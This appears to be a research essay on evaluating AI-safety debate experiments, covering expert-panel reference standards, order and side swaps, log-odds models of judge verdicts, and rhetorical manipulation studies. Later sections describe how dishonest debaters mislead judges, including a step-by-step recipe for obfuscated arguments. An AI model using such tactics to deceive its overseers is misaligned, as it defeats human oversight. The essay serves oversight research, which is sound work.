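Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new diagnostic test without any error-free way to tell who has the disease. They can use a composite reference standard, which is a fixed rule that combines several imperfect tests, or a panel of doctors who look at everything known about a patient and agree on a diagnosis. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used such panels. Among those that gave the panel's size, 46% had only two members, which seems low because researchers use panels for cases that are hard to diagnose. In 83% of the studies, the description of how the panel worked lacked key information or gave it incompletely.

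A composite standard carries over to debates fairly well. Suppose two panels are each right 80% of the time, and researchers keep only the questions on which the panels agree. If the panels' errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of questions and be right on 94% of those. But the remaining questions are probably easier than the discarded ones, and requiring agreement will improve accuracy much less if the panels share a bias.

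In discrepant analysis, researchers recheck only the cases where the new test and the reference disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect reference, reports that researchers typically advise against this method because its estimates are biased.

A judge who answers 1,000 questions by tossing a coin shows the bias. The judge agrees with the panel on 500 of them, including 100 where both are wrong. Researchers send the other 500 to an error-free second panel, which finds that the judge was right on 100. The judge's score rises from 50% to 60%, although a coin toss is right only half the time. The score could only go up because nobody rechecked the 100 shared mistakes, which still count as correct. To avoid this, researchers should also recheck a random sample of the questions on which the judge and panel agreed.

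*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, handles disagreements more carefully, reporting what further testing found but leaving the original performance figures unchanged. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends that researchers without a reliable reference report "positive and negative agreement" and avoid terms that imply they measured accuracy. A debate experiment should likewise report its results as agreement with the panel, not as judge accuracy.

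### Correcting for the panel's errors

If researchers know how often the reference is wrong, they can correct for it. Rearranging the earlier formula gives j = (a − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1). With 74% agreement and a panel that is right 80% of the time, j is (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 90%, which recovers the first judge's true accuracy. For the judge who shares all the panel's opinions, the formula gives 133%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this result shows that the errors were not independent or that the panel is better than researchers assumed.

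On questions of value, nobody knows how often the panel is right. Researchers can still estimate a judge's accuracy under several assumptions about the panel's, as *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* does for software that detects strokes on head scans. For a judge who agrees with the panel 74% of the time, the corrected accuracy is 98% if the panel is right 75% of the time, 84% if it is right 85% of the time and 80% if it is right 90% of the time. Even this wide range assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the panel's. In the stroke study, the reference's reliability had to be guessed partly because the dataset kept only the readers' final consensus, so debate researchers should keep every panel member's individual verdict.

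Errors in the reference can bias results in either direction. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows that when a test and its reference both depend on unreliable expert readings, the test looks less accurate than it is. When the test and reference share the same errors, the test looks more accurate than it is.

Some methods that help medical panels don't carry over to value judgments. In about a quarter of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, the panel also saw what happened to the patient later. A city can find out later whether its shops lost trade, but knowing that won't settle whether the cleaner air was worth the loss.

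### Do experts agree on moral questions?

Philosophers, an obvious choice of expert for moral questions, often disagree about them. Of the professional philosophers surveyed in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), roughly 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 13% would not. About 22% would push someone off a footbridge to save the five, and 56% would not. The rest gave other answers. Two random philosophers who took a side would agree about 70% of the time on the first case and 60% on the second, so one panel of three could easily reach a different verdict from another.

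Philosophers' judgments also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, varied the order of trolley-style dilemmas and described the same medical choice as either lives saved or lives lost. Order and wording influenced philosophers at least as much as other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues did no better, nor did those who had to pause and consider other versions of the case. Small changes matter a lot in these famous puzzles, so philosophers may do better on ordinary decisions. But the results give little reason to trust a single verdict from a philosopher who saw only one version of a question. Researchers could vary the wording and order across panel members, and treat the panel's verdict as unreliable if it changes between versions.

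Experts may find it easier to agree on what a good answer should consider than on the answer itself. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts in moral philosophy to write scoring criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, such as whether an answer identifies a particular consideration or explains a trade-off. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed each set of criteria.

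Two experts checked whether AI models' answers met the criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75, which the researchers call excellent. But this doesn't measure whether the experts would have chosen the same criteria or reached the same conclusion about the dilemma.

The criteria are supposed to be neutral between conclusions. To check this, the researchers had two groups of experts write good answers to 30 of the dilemmas, with the first group arguing for randomly assigned conclusions and the second for the opposite ones. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1 (p = 0.56). These similar averages are limited evidence of neutrality. Even if the criteria for each dilemma strongly favoured one conclusion, random assignment would have put each group on the favoured side about half the time, so the averages would still have been nearly equal.

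Experts trying to write good answers earned only about half the available credit under other experts' criteria. This must be partly because nobody can cover more than 20 points well in 500 words, but it also suggests that experts differ over what an answer should include.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many of the criteria are too narrow. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, whatever line of argument they take. Zhu and Lazar had one AI model check 11,450 of the criteria against this rule and a second model review the proposed changes. They changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 AI models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

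AI models decided which criteria were at fault, so the 44% figure is far from certain. Looser criteria will also raise scores even if the original ones were sound. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, so the new criteria may be worse at separating good answers from mediocre ones. Still, rewording alone changed scores by 18 points, so a score can depend heavily on how experts write the standard.

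Debate researchers could use such criteria to score the reasons judges give for their verdicts. If judges mention 6 of an expert's 20 considerations before a debate and 13 after, the debate has probably broadened their view of the question. But they might just be repeating what the debaters said. Two judges with the same score could also still reach opposite verdicts.

### Who belongs on the panel?

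Knowing a subject and judging arguments about it are different skills. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes this point about comparing debate judges with experts, noting that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. For strategic questions, researchers can choose panel members by the accuracy of their past forecasts. No such record exists for questions of value, because nobody has scored past answers to them.

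Moral philosophers may still be useful panel members, because they know many of the standard arguments and can spot when two of a judge's principles conflict. But these skills don't give them authority over how a city should weigh clean air against trade, or over what someone else should enjoy. Even if ten travel writers all preferred Alaska, a traveller who picked Bali because she likes heat would not be making a mistake.

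One way around this is to ask the panel a conditional question. The traveller first says what she wants from a holiday, and the panel then decides which destination would suit someone with those priorities. That is much closer to a factual question, and the panel's experience gives it a real advantage, but the panel's answer cannot show whether her priorities are good.

When panel members vote according to their own priorities, whoever selects the panel can largely decide the result. Suppose that, after careful thought, 80% of residents but only 20% of shopkeepers would close the city centre to cars. A panel of two residents and one shopkeeper will vote for closure about 70% of the time. With two shopkeepers and one resident, the figure falls to about 30%. A judge who favours closure could therefore score well against the first panel and badly against the second while giving the same verdicts.

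Random selection makes it harder to rig the panel, but someone still has to decide whether to draw from the city's residents or from everyone who drives into it. Researchers should fix the selection rule in advance and report results for each group. They can also measure how much the choice of members matters. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, split six experts into two panels and gave both the same 20 patients to check how often the panels agreed.

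Another problem is that deliberative panels usually end up split. If 60% of the panel favour closure after a weekend of discussion, treating closure as the correct answer marks every judge who sides with the other 40% as wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects some moral disagreements to persist even after ideal reflection, and recommends that an AI system faced with one either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or leave the matter to further human deliberation. A panel should therefore be able to return "contested". *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children*, a study of infections, similarly classifies a patient's diagnosis as "indeterminate" if the experts reach no majority.

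Researchers can also compare the panel's split with the judges'. If 60% of the panel and 58% of judges favour closure, the debate may have helped the judges about as much as the weekend helped the panel. But the overall figures could match even if most residents on the panel favoured closure and most residents among the judges opposed it, so researchers should compare residents with residents and shopkeepers with shopkeepers.

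Deliberative panels are expensive, so most experiments will have panel verdicts on only a few questions. A judge who agrees with the panel on 16 questions out of 20 scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

### Keeping the panel away from the debate

Panel members should reach their verdicts without reading the debate. If they read it, a persuasive falsehood could mislead both the panel and the judge, making them agree more often. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem incorporation bias. Bertens and colleagues warn that a panel that sees the result of the test under study may give it too much weight and make the test look more accurate than it is.

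Researchers who have already seen the judges' verdicts may choose panel members or write a briefing in a way that favours those verdicts, perhaps without meaning to. Collecting the panel's verdicts before the judges' prevents this.

Like judges, panel members should vote before they talk to each other. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* describes a panel of three doctors who did not see one another's diagnoses, so that neither group pressure nor a dominant personality could sway them. But discussion can help, since one member may know something the others don't. Bertens and colleagues conclude that researchers don't yet know whether group decisions are better than separate ones. Recording verdicts before and after discussion would show how much the discussion changed them.

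A panel that hasn't seen the debate may mark a well-informed judge as wrong because the debaters found a decisive fact that the experts missed. Medicine has a partial remedy called staged unblinding. The panel first decides without the result of the test under study, then sees that result and decides again. In a debate experiment, the panel would give one verdict from its own research and another after reading the transcript. Researchers would score judges against the first verdict and ask any panel member who switched to explain why. If the reason is a new fact, other experts can check it, but a switch made only because the transcript seemed convincing is weak evidence that the debate was any good.

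### The limit on what a panel can certify

Suppose researchers somehow know that a panel is right on 80% of questions, and a judge agrees with it on 95%. In the worst case, that 95% includes all of the 20% the panel gets wrong, so the judge is sure to be right on only 75% of questions. In general, agreement a with a panel of accuracy r guarantees the judge an accuracy of at least a + r − 1. This minimum is at most r, even when the judge always agrees with the panel, so agreement alone can never show that a judge is better than the panel. The correction formula can put a judge's accuracy above the panel's, but only if researchers assume that the judge's errors are independent of the panel's.

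Bowman and colleagues accept this limit in their design, where the experts' evaluation is an upper bound on the quality of supervision. They hope to find methods that work so reliably under expert checking that people can keep using them once AI systems know more than any expert. An expert panel would then count some of the best verdicts as mistakes, because a judge who had learned something new and true from the debaters would disagree with the panel.

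## Does the verdict survive swapping the sides and the debaters?

Researchers can also test a judge without a panel by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes. For example, whether a city should close its centre to cars doesn't depend on which argument the judge reads first or which of two AI systems argues for closure.

Three swaps are useful. In an order swap, the judge reads the same arguments in the opposite order. In a side swap, researchers rerun the debate with each debater defending the other's answer. In a strength swap, they deliberately make one debater stronger and run the debate twice, so that the stronger debater defends each answer once.

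Swapping sides between a strong model and a weak one also moves the stronger debater to the other side, but the two models may differ in style as well as skill, and the judge may prefer one for reasons other than skill. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which AI judges favoured responses from their own model family. A strength swap avoids this problem if both debaters are copies of one model and only one has a handicap, such as a shorter word limit.

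Researchers can swap the order of the arguments only if the debaters wrote them at the same time. Carro and colleagues (2025) could not reorder their sequential debates because the second speaker's arguments replied to the first speaker's. Such a debate has to be rerun with the other debater starting, which can change the arguments. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence between AI models playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant. Early on, all three took more right-leaning positions when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning positions when the Democrat did. The choice of first speaker made little difference by the closing remarks.

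### A model of the verdict

Effects on a percentage don't add up neatly, since an answer that already wins 95% of the time cannot gain another ten points. Statisticians therefore usually add effects on the log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)). Log-odds of 0 mean that A wins 50% of the time, and log-odds of 1 mean that it wins 73%. A simple model of a debate is:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = a + b ± g ± o

Here a is the answer effect, meaning how much easier A is to defend than B, and b is the judge's own leaning towards A. The skill gap g counts for A if the stronger debater defends it and against A otherwise. The order effect o counts for A if the judge reads A's case first and against A otherwise. (If judges prefer the case they read second, o is negative.)

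| Who defends A | Position of A's case | Log-odds of a verdict for A |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger debater | First | a + b + g + o |
| Stronger debater | Second | a + b + g − o |
| Weaker debater | First | a + b − g + o |
| Weaker debater | Second | a + b − g − o |

An order swap changes only the sign of o, so the order effect is half the resulting change in log-odds. A strength swap gives g in the same way. Averaging the log-odds across all four rows cancels o and g, leaving a + b.

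Suppose A wins 85% of debates when the stronger debater defends it and 45% when the weaker one does, with order balanced. The mean, 65%, reflects the answer and the judge's leaning, and the 40-point gap reflects the difference in the debaters' strength. In log-odds, the two win rates are 1.73 and −0.20. Their average, 0.77, is a + b, and half their difference, 0.97, is g. Under the model, A would therefore win 68% of debates between equally strong debaters.

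That is slightly more than the 65% mean. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model for AI judges that compare pairs of responses, and its authors warn that averaging percentages over both orders is not the same as removing the order effect. The mean and the model's prediction can differ greatly. If A won 99% of debates with the stronger debater and 30% with the weaker one, the mean would be 64.5%, but the model would predict 87% for equal debaters.

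The prediction depends on the assumption that skill and order don't interact, but *When Order Matters* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. When one strong model and two weak ones discussed questions, the strong model had less influence if it spoke last than first, but this disadvantage shrank as the gap in ability grew. Researchers can check for such an interaction by running all four combinations in the table.

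Researchers should also rerun some debates unchanged. If 12% of verdicts change on a plain rerun and 15% change after a side swap, the swap itself accounts for few of the changes.

### How large are order effects?

Some AI judges' verdicts depend heavily on the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that reversing the order of two answers led to inconsistent verdicts from three small models: 25% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

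The effect of order can also vary between tasks for the same judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and for 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no order effect when the same model compared answers to factual questions. Researchers therefore can't use an estimate of the effect from another experiment.

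How researchers count changes also matters. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), which describes a debate system for spotting fake news, tests the effect of changing the speaking order and the names of the sides. Its judges score each case on a 35-point scale, and the paper counts a change of up to five points as strong consistency. A change that small could still reverse a close verdict, so researchers should also report how often the verdict reverses.

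Averaging over both orders removes the order effect, but the judge can still be wrong. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when AI judges chose a score from a list, balancing the order of the list brought their scores closer to human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for the judges with the strongest order effects. The other four comparisons were inconclusive.

### The leaning that swaps leave in place

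No swap changes a or b, so researchers can measure only their sum, which is 0.77 in the worked example. The judge could be neutral and A easier to defend (a = 0.77, b = 0), or the answers could be equally easy to defend and the judge biased towards A (a = 0, b = 0.77). A could even be harder to defend, with a judge who strongly favours it (a = −1, b = 1.77). All three explanations predict the same win rates in every row of the table.

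Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for AI judges that compare pairs of answers. No number of comparisons can separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias toward some fixed feature of the answer, such as elaborate wording. In their tests, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much each contributed. They could, however, estimate the effect of answer order, because the same pair can appear in either order.

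Their remedy is to write the same content in a terse version and an elaborate one. The two versions are then equal in quality by design, so the judge's choices between them measure its preference for elaboration. Debate researchers could do this with a long and a short version of the same argument. But they can't use this method to measure a judge's leaning towards one answer, because arguments for different answers, such as closing the city centre and leaving it open, can't have the same content.

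Rewording the motion can show whether its wording affects the verdict. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 still favoured the side supporting the motion after the labels were shuffled, perhaps because it tended to agree with whatever the motion proposed. To test for this, researchers could run half the debates on "the city should close its centre to cars" and half on "the city should keep its centre open to cars". If closure wins more often when the motion proposes it, the wording is affecting the verdict.

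Comparing several judges shows only how their leanings differ, not whether any of them is neutral. If one judge's log-odds for A are 0.77 and another's are −0.40 on the same debates, and both respond to the arguments in the same way, their leanings differ by 1.17.

Swapping sides may also fail to remove bias caused by the debaters' preferences. If both debaters favour A and argue better for answers they favour, as the models in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues may have done, A keeps its advantage after the swap.

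### Moving a rhetorical trick from one side to the other

Researchers can swap other things besides the debaters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks sway human judges. In each of four short detective stories, AI debaters accused two suspects, one guilty and one innocent. The judges had not read the stories.

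The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments so that the debater kept returning to the facts it had stated first, used logical fallacies, adopted technical or legal jargon, or argued at greater length. For each story, they applied each of these four techniques to each side in two versions and included one unmanipulated debate, for a total of 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

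Participants chose side A 66.9% of the time when the manipulation was on side A and 49.7% of the time when it was on side B. The researchers fitted the model ln(P(A)/P(B)) = α + βX, where X is 1 for a manipulation on A, −1 for one on B and 0 for none, and estimated β at 0.37 (p = 0.002). The average shift towards the manipulated side was 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the gap the model estimates between the two placements.

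The four techniques had estimated effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The differences between them were also not statistically significant (p = 0.956).

This design would work without an answer key, because the model uses only which side a participant chose and which side had the manipulation, not who committed the crime. For example, researchers could put the same jargon into the case for closing the city centre and then into the case against it. If the jargon adds no relevant information, the verdict shouldn't depend on which side uses it.

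The shift is a poor guide to accuracy, though. A 17-point gap between the two placements caps average accuracy at about 91%, by the same arithmetic as for the steering gap in consultancy. These stories did have an answer key, and participants who judged manipulated debates were right only about 52% of the time.

The 8.6-point figure also calls for caution because it describes tricks selected for their effect on AI judges. Liu and colleagues first tried each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so a judge who found them more convincing wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

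A more serious limitation is that the opponent's arguments stayed the same in every version. This isolated the effect of the trick, but it meant the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or complain about the jargon. The experiment shows that judges are susceptible to rhetoric, but it doesn't test rebuttal, the main protection that debate is supposed to offer.

Judges were too poor at noticing manipulation for their own reports to replace the swap. They reported biased reasoning in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the unmanipulated ones, and only 30% of those who saw a manipulated debate correctly said which side the manipulation was on.

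The study also shows why researchers should swap the order within each question. The guilty suspect's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the order within each story never changed. Participants were right 63% of the time when that accuser spoke first and 41% when second. Liu and colleagues treat the gap as an order effect, the opposite of the second-speaker advantage among AI judges in 2025, but the two stories in which that accuser spoke first may have been easier.

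### A judge who ignores the debate

As with a retest, a judge who always picks A passes every swap. A judge who tosses a coin also looks unaffected by the swaps on average, because A wins about half the time in every condition, even though many individual verdicts change.

A strong leaning can also hide the effect of skill. If a + b were 4 instead of 0.77 in the worked example, the same difference in skill would produce win rates of 99.3% and 95.4%. The gap would shrink from 40 points to four, even though skill would have the same effect on the log-odds of the judge's verdict.

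Researchers should therefore pair each swap with a sensitivity test, in which they change something that should affect the verdict. Suppose a judge favours closing the city centre in 80% of debates, and the best evidence for closure is a study showing that shops in a similar city took more money after its centre closed. The researchers remove the study, and the figure falls to 55%. When they instead remove an unimportant passage of the same length, it falls to 77%. About 22 of the 25 points seem to come from losing the evidence, and the other 3 from shortening the argument.

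Researchers can remove a study from one debater's argument and check the effect without an answer key, because they know which way the verdict should move. They must also remove the opponent's replies to the study, or the judge will still learn about it.

Removing evidence is not always a fair test of whether a judge used it, because the judge may have other good reasons for the same verdict. Reversing the evidence is a stronger test. In a debate about a fictional city, for example, a study could report that shops took in more money in one version and less in the other. A judge who gives the same verdict just as often in both versions probably isn't using the study.

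*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* includes a test of this kind on questions with an answer key. The debaters could normally support their claims with quotes from a story, which a program had verified. When the researchers removed the quotes, AI judges became less accurate because debaters defending wrong answers could lie more easily. Judges who read only the quotes were more accurate than those who read both quotes and arguments. Evidently, the judges used the quotes, and some of the arguments misled them.

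### Should a stronger debater make no difference?

Judges should ignore the order of the arguments, but it's less clear that they should be unaffected by the debaters' strength. A stronger debater may win by finding better reasons. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In 67% of those cases, one cause was a poor choice of quotes by the debater defending the right answer. A stronger debater on that side would probably have led judges to the right answer in some of these cases, but each corrected verdict would have counted as a failure of invariance in a test that swaps stronger and weaker debaters.

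One way to tell better reasons from better delivery is to plan them separately. Liu and colleagues wrote one plan for each speech's arguments and evidence and another for its style. In a strength swap, the stronger debater could plan the arguments and evidence for both sides, with each debater writing its own speeches from that plan. If the gap between the two assignments fell from 40 points to 10, most of the stronger debater's advantage would have come from finding better material.

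That part of the gap would not be the judge's fault, but it would still be a problem for oversight, because whichever answer got the weaker debater would be defended less completely. Using equally strong debaters would address this better than asking the judge to ignore good arguments.

### Creating a difference in strength

Researchers can create a strength gap by using a larger model on one side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* compares 20 versions of four models, and the choice of model had the greatest influence on how persuasive a debater was. But two models can differ in many ways besides strength, including how much the judge likes their style.

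Best-of-n sampling varies a debater's strength without changing the model. The debater writes n versions of each argument, and another model picks the one it rates most persuasive. Comparing n = 1 with n = 16 then compares a weaker and a stronger version of the same debater. This method worked better than having the debater revise its arguments after criticism. However, the selecting model may favor arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses as well as good arguments, particularly if it is the same model as the judge.

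A word limit is the easiest handicap to apply. When debaters were limited to 100, 200 or 300 words, those with higher limits were more persuasive to GPT-4-Turbo. A shorter limit leaves less room for evidence, but GPT-4-Turbo was also biased toward longer arguments regardless of their content, so the gap in persuasiveness would partly measure that bias. It would be best to use at least two handicapping methods and check whether they give similar results.

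Whichever method they choose, researchers should first confirm that the debater they call stronger wins more often on a separate set of questions, with each debater arguing both sides. Otherwise, a small gap might only mean that the handicap didn't work.

### How many debates are enough?

Very small experiments can't show much about the effect of swapping sides. Roush and colleagues tested their debating system against human-written cases in 20 debates. It won nine of the ten in which it opposed the policy and eight of the ten in which it supported it. The win rates differ by ten points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 30 points either way.

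For the example in which A wins 85% and 45% of the time, the approximate 95% margins of error would be as follows.

| Debates with each assignment | Margin on the 40-point gap | Margin on the 65% mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±38 points | ±19 points |
| 50 | ±17 points | ±8 points |
| 100 | ±12 points | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±6 points | ±3 points |

A hundred debates with each assignment would therefore be enough to detect a large effect of strength, but not to measure it precisely. Detecting smaller effects requires larger samples. Liu and colleagues had 72 to 76 participants for each rhetorical technique. They would have needed about 250 for each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the overall one.

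These calculations treat every verdict as independent, which is wrong if many verdicts concern the same question. The 369 participants judged debates about only four stories, so readers can infer little from the interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points about how much the effect would vary across other stories. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about debate in general should run each swap on many questions. With a fixed budget, one pair of swapped debates on each of 100 questions would usually be more informative than 25 pairs on each of four.

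## If one answer keeps winning between equal debaters, is it better supported?

Having copies of one model argue both sides is the simplest way to stop a difference in skill from affecting the verdict. Suppose two copies debate whether a city should close its centre to cars. The judge reads the case for closure first in half of the debates, and closure wins 80 of the 100 debates. Neither skill nor reading order can easily explain that result, so a researcher might conclude that closure has the better case.

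Inferring that the winning answer is better supported depends on three premises. The better-supported answer must be easier to defend, which Irving and colleagues assumed when they claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge must be able to recognise the better case. And the model must argue for both answers with equal skill, even if one answer gives it better material.

Running more debates doesn't test any of these premises. Going from 100 debates to 10,000 shrinks the margin of error on the 80% from about eight points to less than one. But if the judge is biased against cars, or the model argues half-heartedly for keeping them, the same fault affects every debate. In the log-odds model, extra debates only give a more precise estimate of a + b, the answer's advantage plus the judge's leaning.

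### Does the right answer usually win?

When copies of one model debate questions that have an answer key, judge accuracy equals the right answer's average win rate, so these experiments test fairly directly whether an answer that keeps winning is better supported.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had no help. The researchers also held a tournament between different debaters and gave each one separate Elo ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters had higher ratings for defending right ones, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. This is good evidence for the first premise, at least on questions about a text that the debaters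 can quote.

However, an average of 76% doesn't show how much to trust a lopsided result on a single question. The right answer might win 76% of debates on every question, and then the majority verdict over a hundred debates would almost always be right. Or it might win every debate on 76% of questions and lose every debate on the rest. In that case, an answer that won all hundred debates would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Researchers can find out which pattern is closer to the truth by running many debates on each question.

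In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested whether the right answer still wins after debaters are trained to win. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, without an answer key by having it debate copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain in accuracy.

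The researchers also compared debate with three forms of consultancy to see why debate helped.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, defending the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Consultants for each answer, read separately, with the judge's scores averaged | 72% |
| Consultants for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the evidence for both answers. Rebuttal seems to have added little, since judges were just as accurate after single-round debates, in which neither side could reply. Training also nearly doubled the number of words debaters quoted from the story. The right answer probably won because the story contained better quotes for it. Debaters arguing about closing a city centre can similarly cite traffic counts, but no quote can settle how much clean air matters compared with trade.

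*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as judges and debaters on 20 questions from each of four datasets. It compared the results with each model's ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI responses. On three datasets, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were neither better nor worse at producing wrong verdicts. On the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. So the right answer's advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' ability, unlike in the earlier tournament. With only 20 questions per dataset, though, the study could have missed a modest trend.

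Engels and colleagues estimate from these trends that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time in overseeing a system rated 400 points above the initial judge, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. The estimate is an extrapolation, since their models' ratings spanned only 274 points, but it suggests that the second premise could fail when the gap in ability is large. They also acknowledge that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true, which they did not try to measure.

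### Human debaters at OpenAI

The early experiments with people were less encouraging. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in 2019 on tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

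The debates did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. They often chose a misleading way to break the problem down and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Judges tended to do worse when the honest debater only attacked this breakdown instead of presenting their own case.

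Barnes and colleagues changed the rules in response. The debaters had to narrow the argument to one disputed claim at a time, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last claim. A debater could also question a copy of the opponent that did not know how the debate had continued, and when the debaters were people, a teammate played the copy. A dishonest debater who had used a word vaguely then risked giving two inconsistent meanings for it. These rules helped but did not solve the problem of arguments too large for either debater to check.

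### How an obfuscated argument works

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, give a recipe for such an argument:

1. Start with the answer to be defended, which may be false.
2. Find a substantial claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Defend the claim in the same way, and keep going.

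If the answer is false, the debater defending it soon has many plausible claims, a few of which are false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each claim has a small chance of being false.

Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because a sound argument may also have 1,000 steps. Against a sound argument, a dishonest opponent can point out that if each step is 99.9% certain and errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that every step is right. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, a few steps that check out, and two debaters who disagree about whether there is an error elsewhere.

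Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but a dishonest debater can claim that it is by saying that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably knowing which one would amount to being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. But they report that they could build arguments with no such giveaway for all the physics questions they were studying.

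Obfuscation can raise or lower an answer's win rate, depending on the burden of proof. If the judge accepts any argument in which the opponent fails to find a flaw, the side with the longer argument may win. If the judge rejects any argument too long to check, a right answer with a complicated justification will keep losing. So a lopsided result between equal debaters could simply mean that one answer is easier to obfuscate.

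### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol intended to reduce this problem. A prover proposes an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few subclaims. An estimator gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then chooses one subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. The prover earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

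Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can say that each is 90% likely to be true and that the conclusion, which needs all ten, is false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, and the prover gains very little. The estimator can therefore beat an obfuscated argument on average by admitting that it doesn't know where the flaw is, and it doesn't need much more computation than the prover to do so.

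For a right answer to win, the protocol must also assume that the prover can answer all the subclaims correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. The claim that most studies support a drug has a ρ of 4 if two thirds of them do, however many studies there are. A conclusion that depends on all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. A smaller ρ is better because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds.

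The prover loses if the only available arguments for a true answer are unstable. This is a cautious rule for oversight, but it means that losing is not evidence that an answer is false. The guarantees also hold on average over many questions, not for each one. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers traced to the definition of stability and corrected. The guarantees are purely theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test how well the ideas work in training language models.

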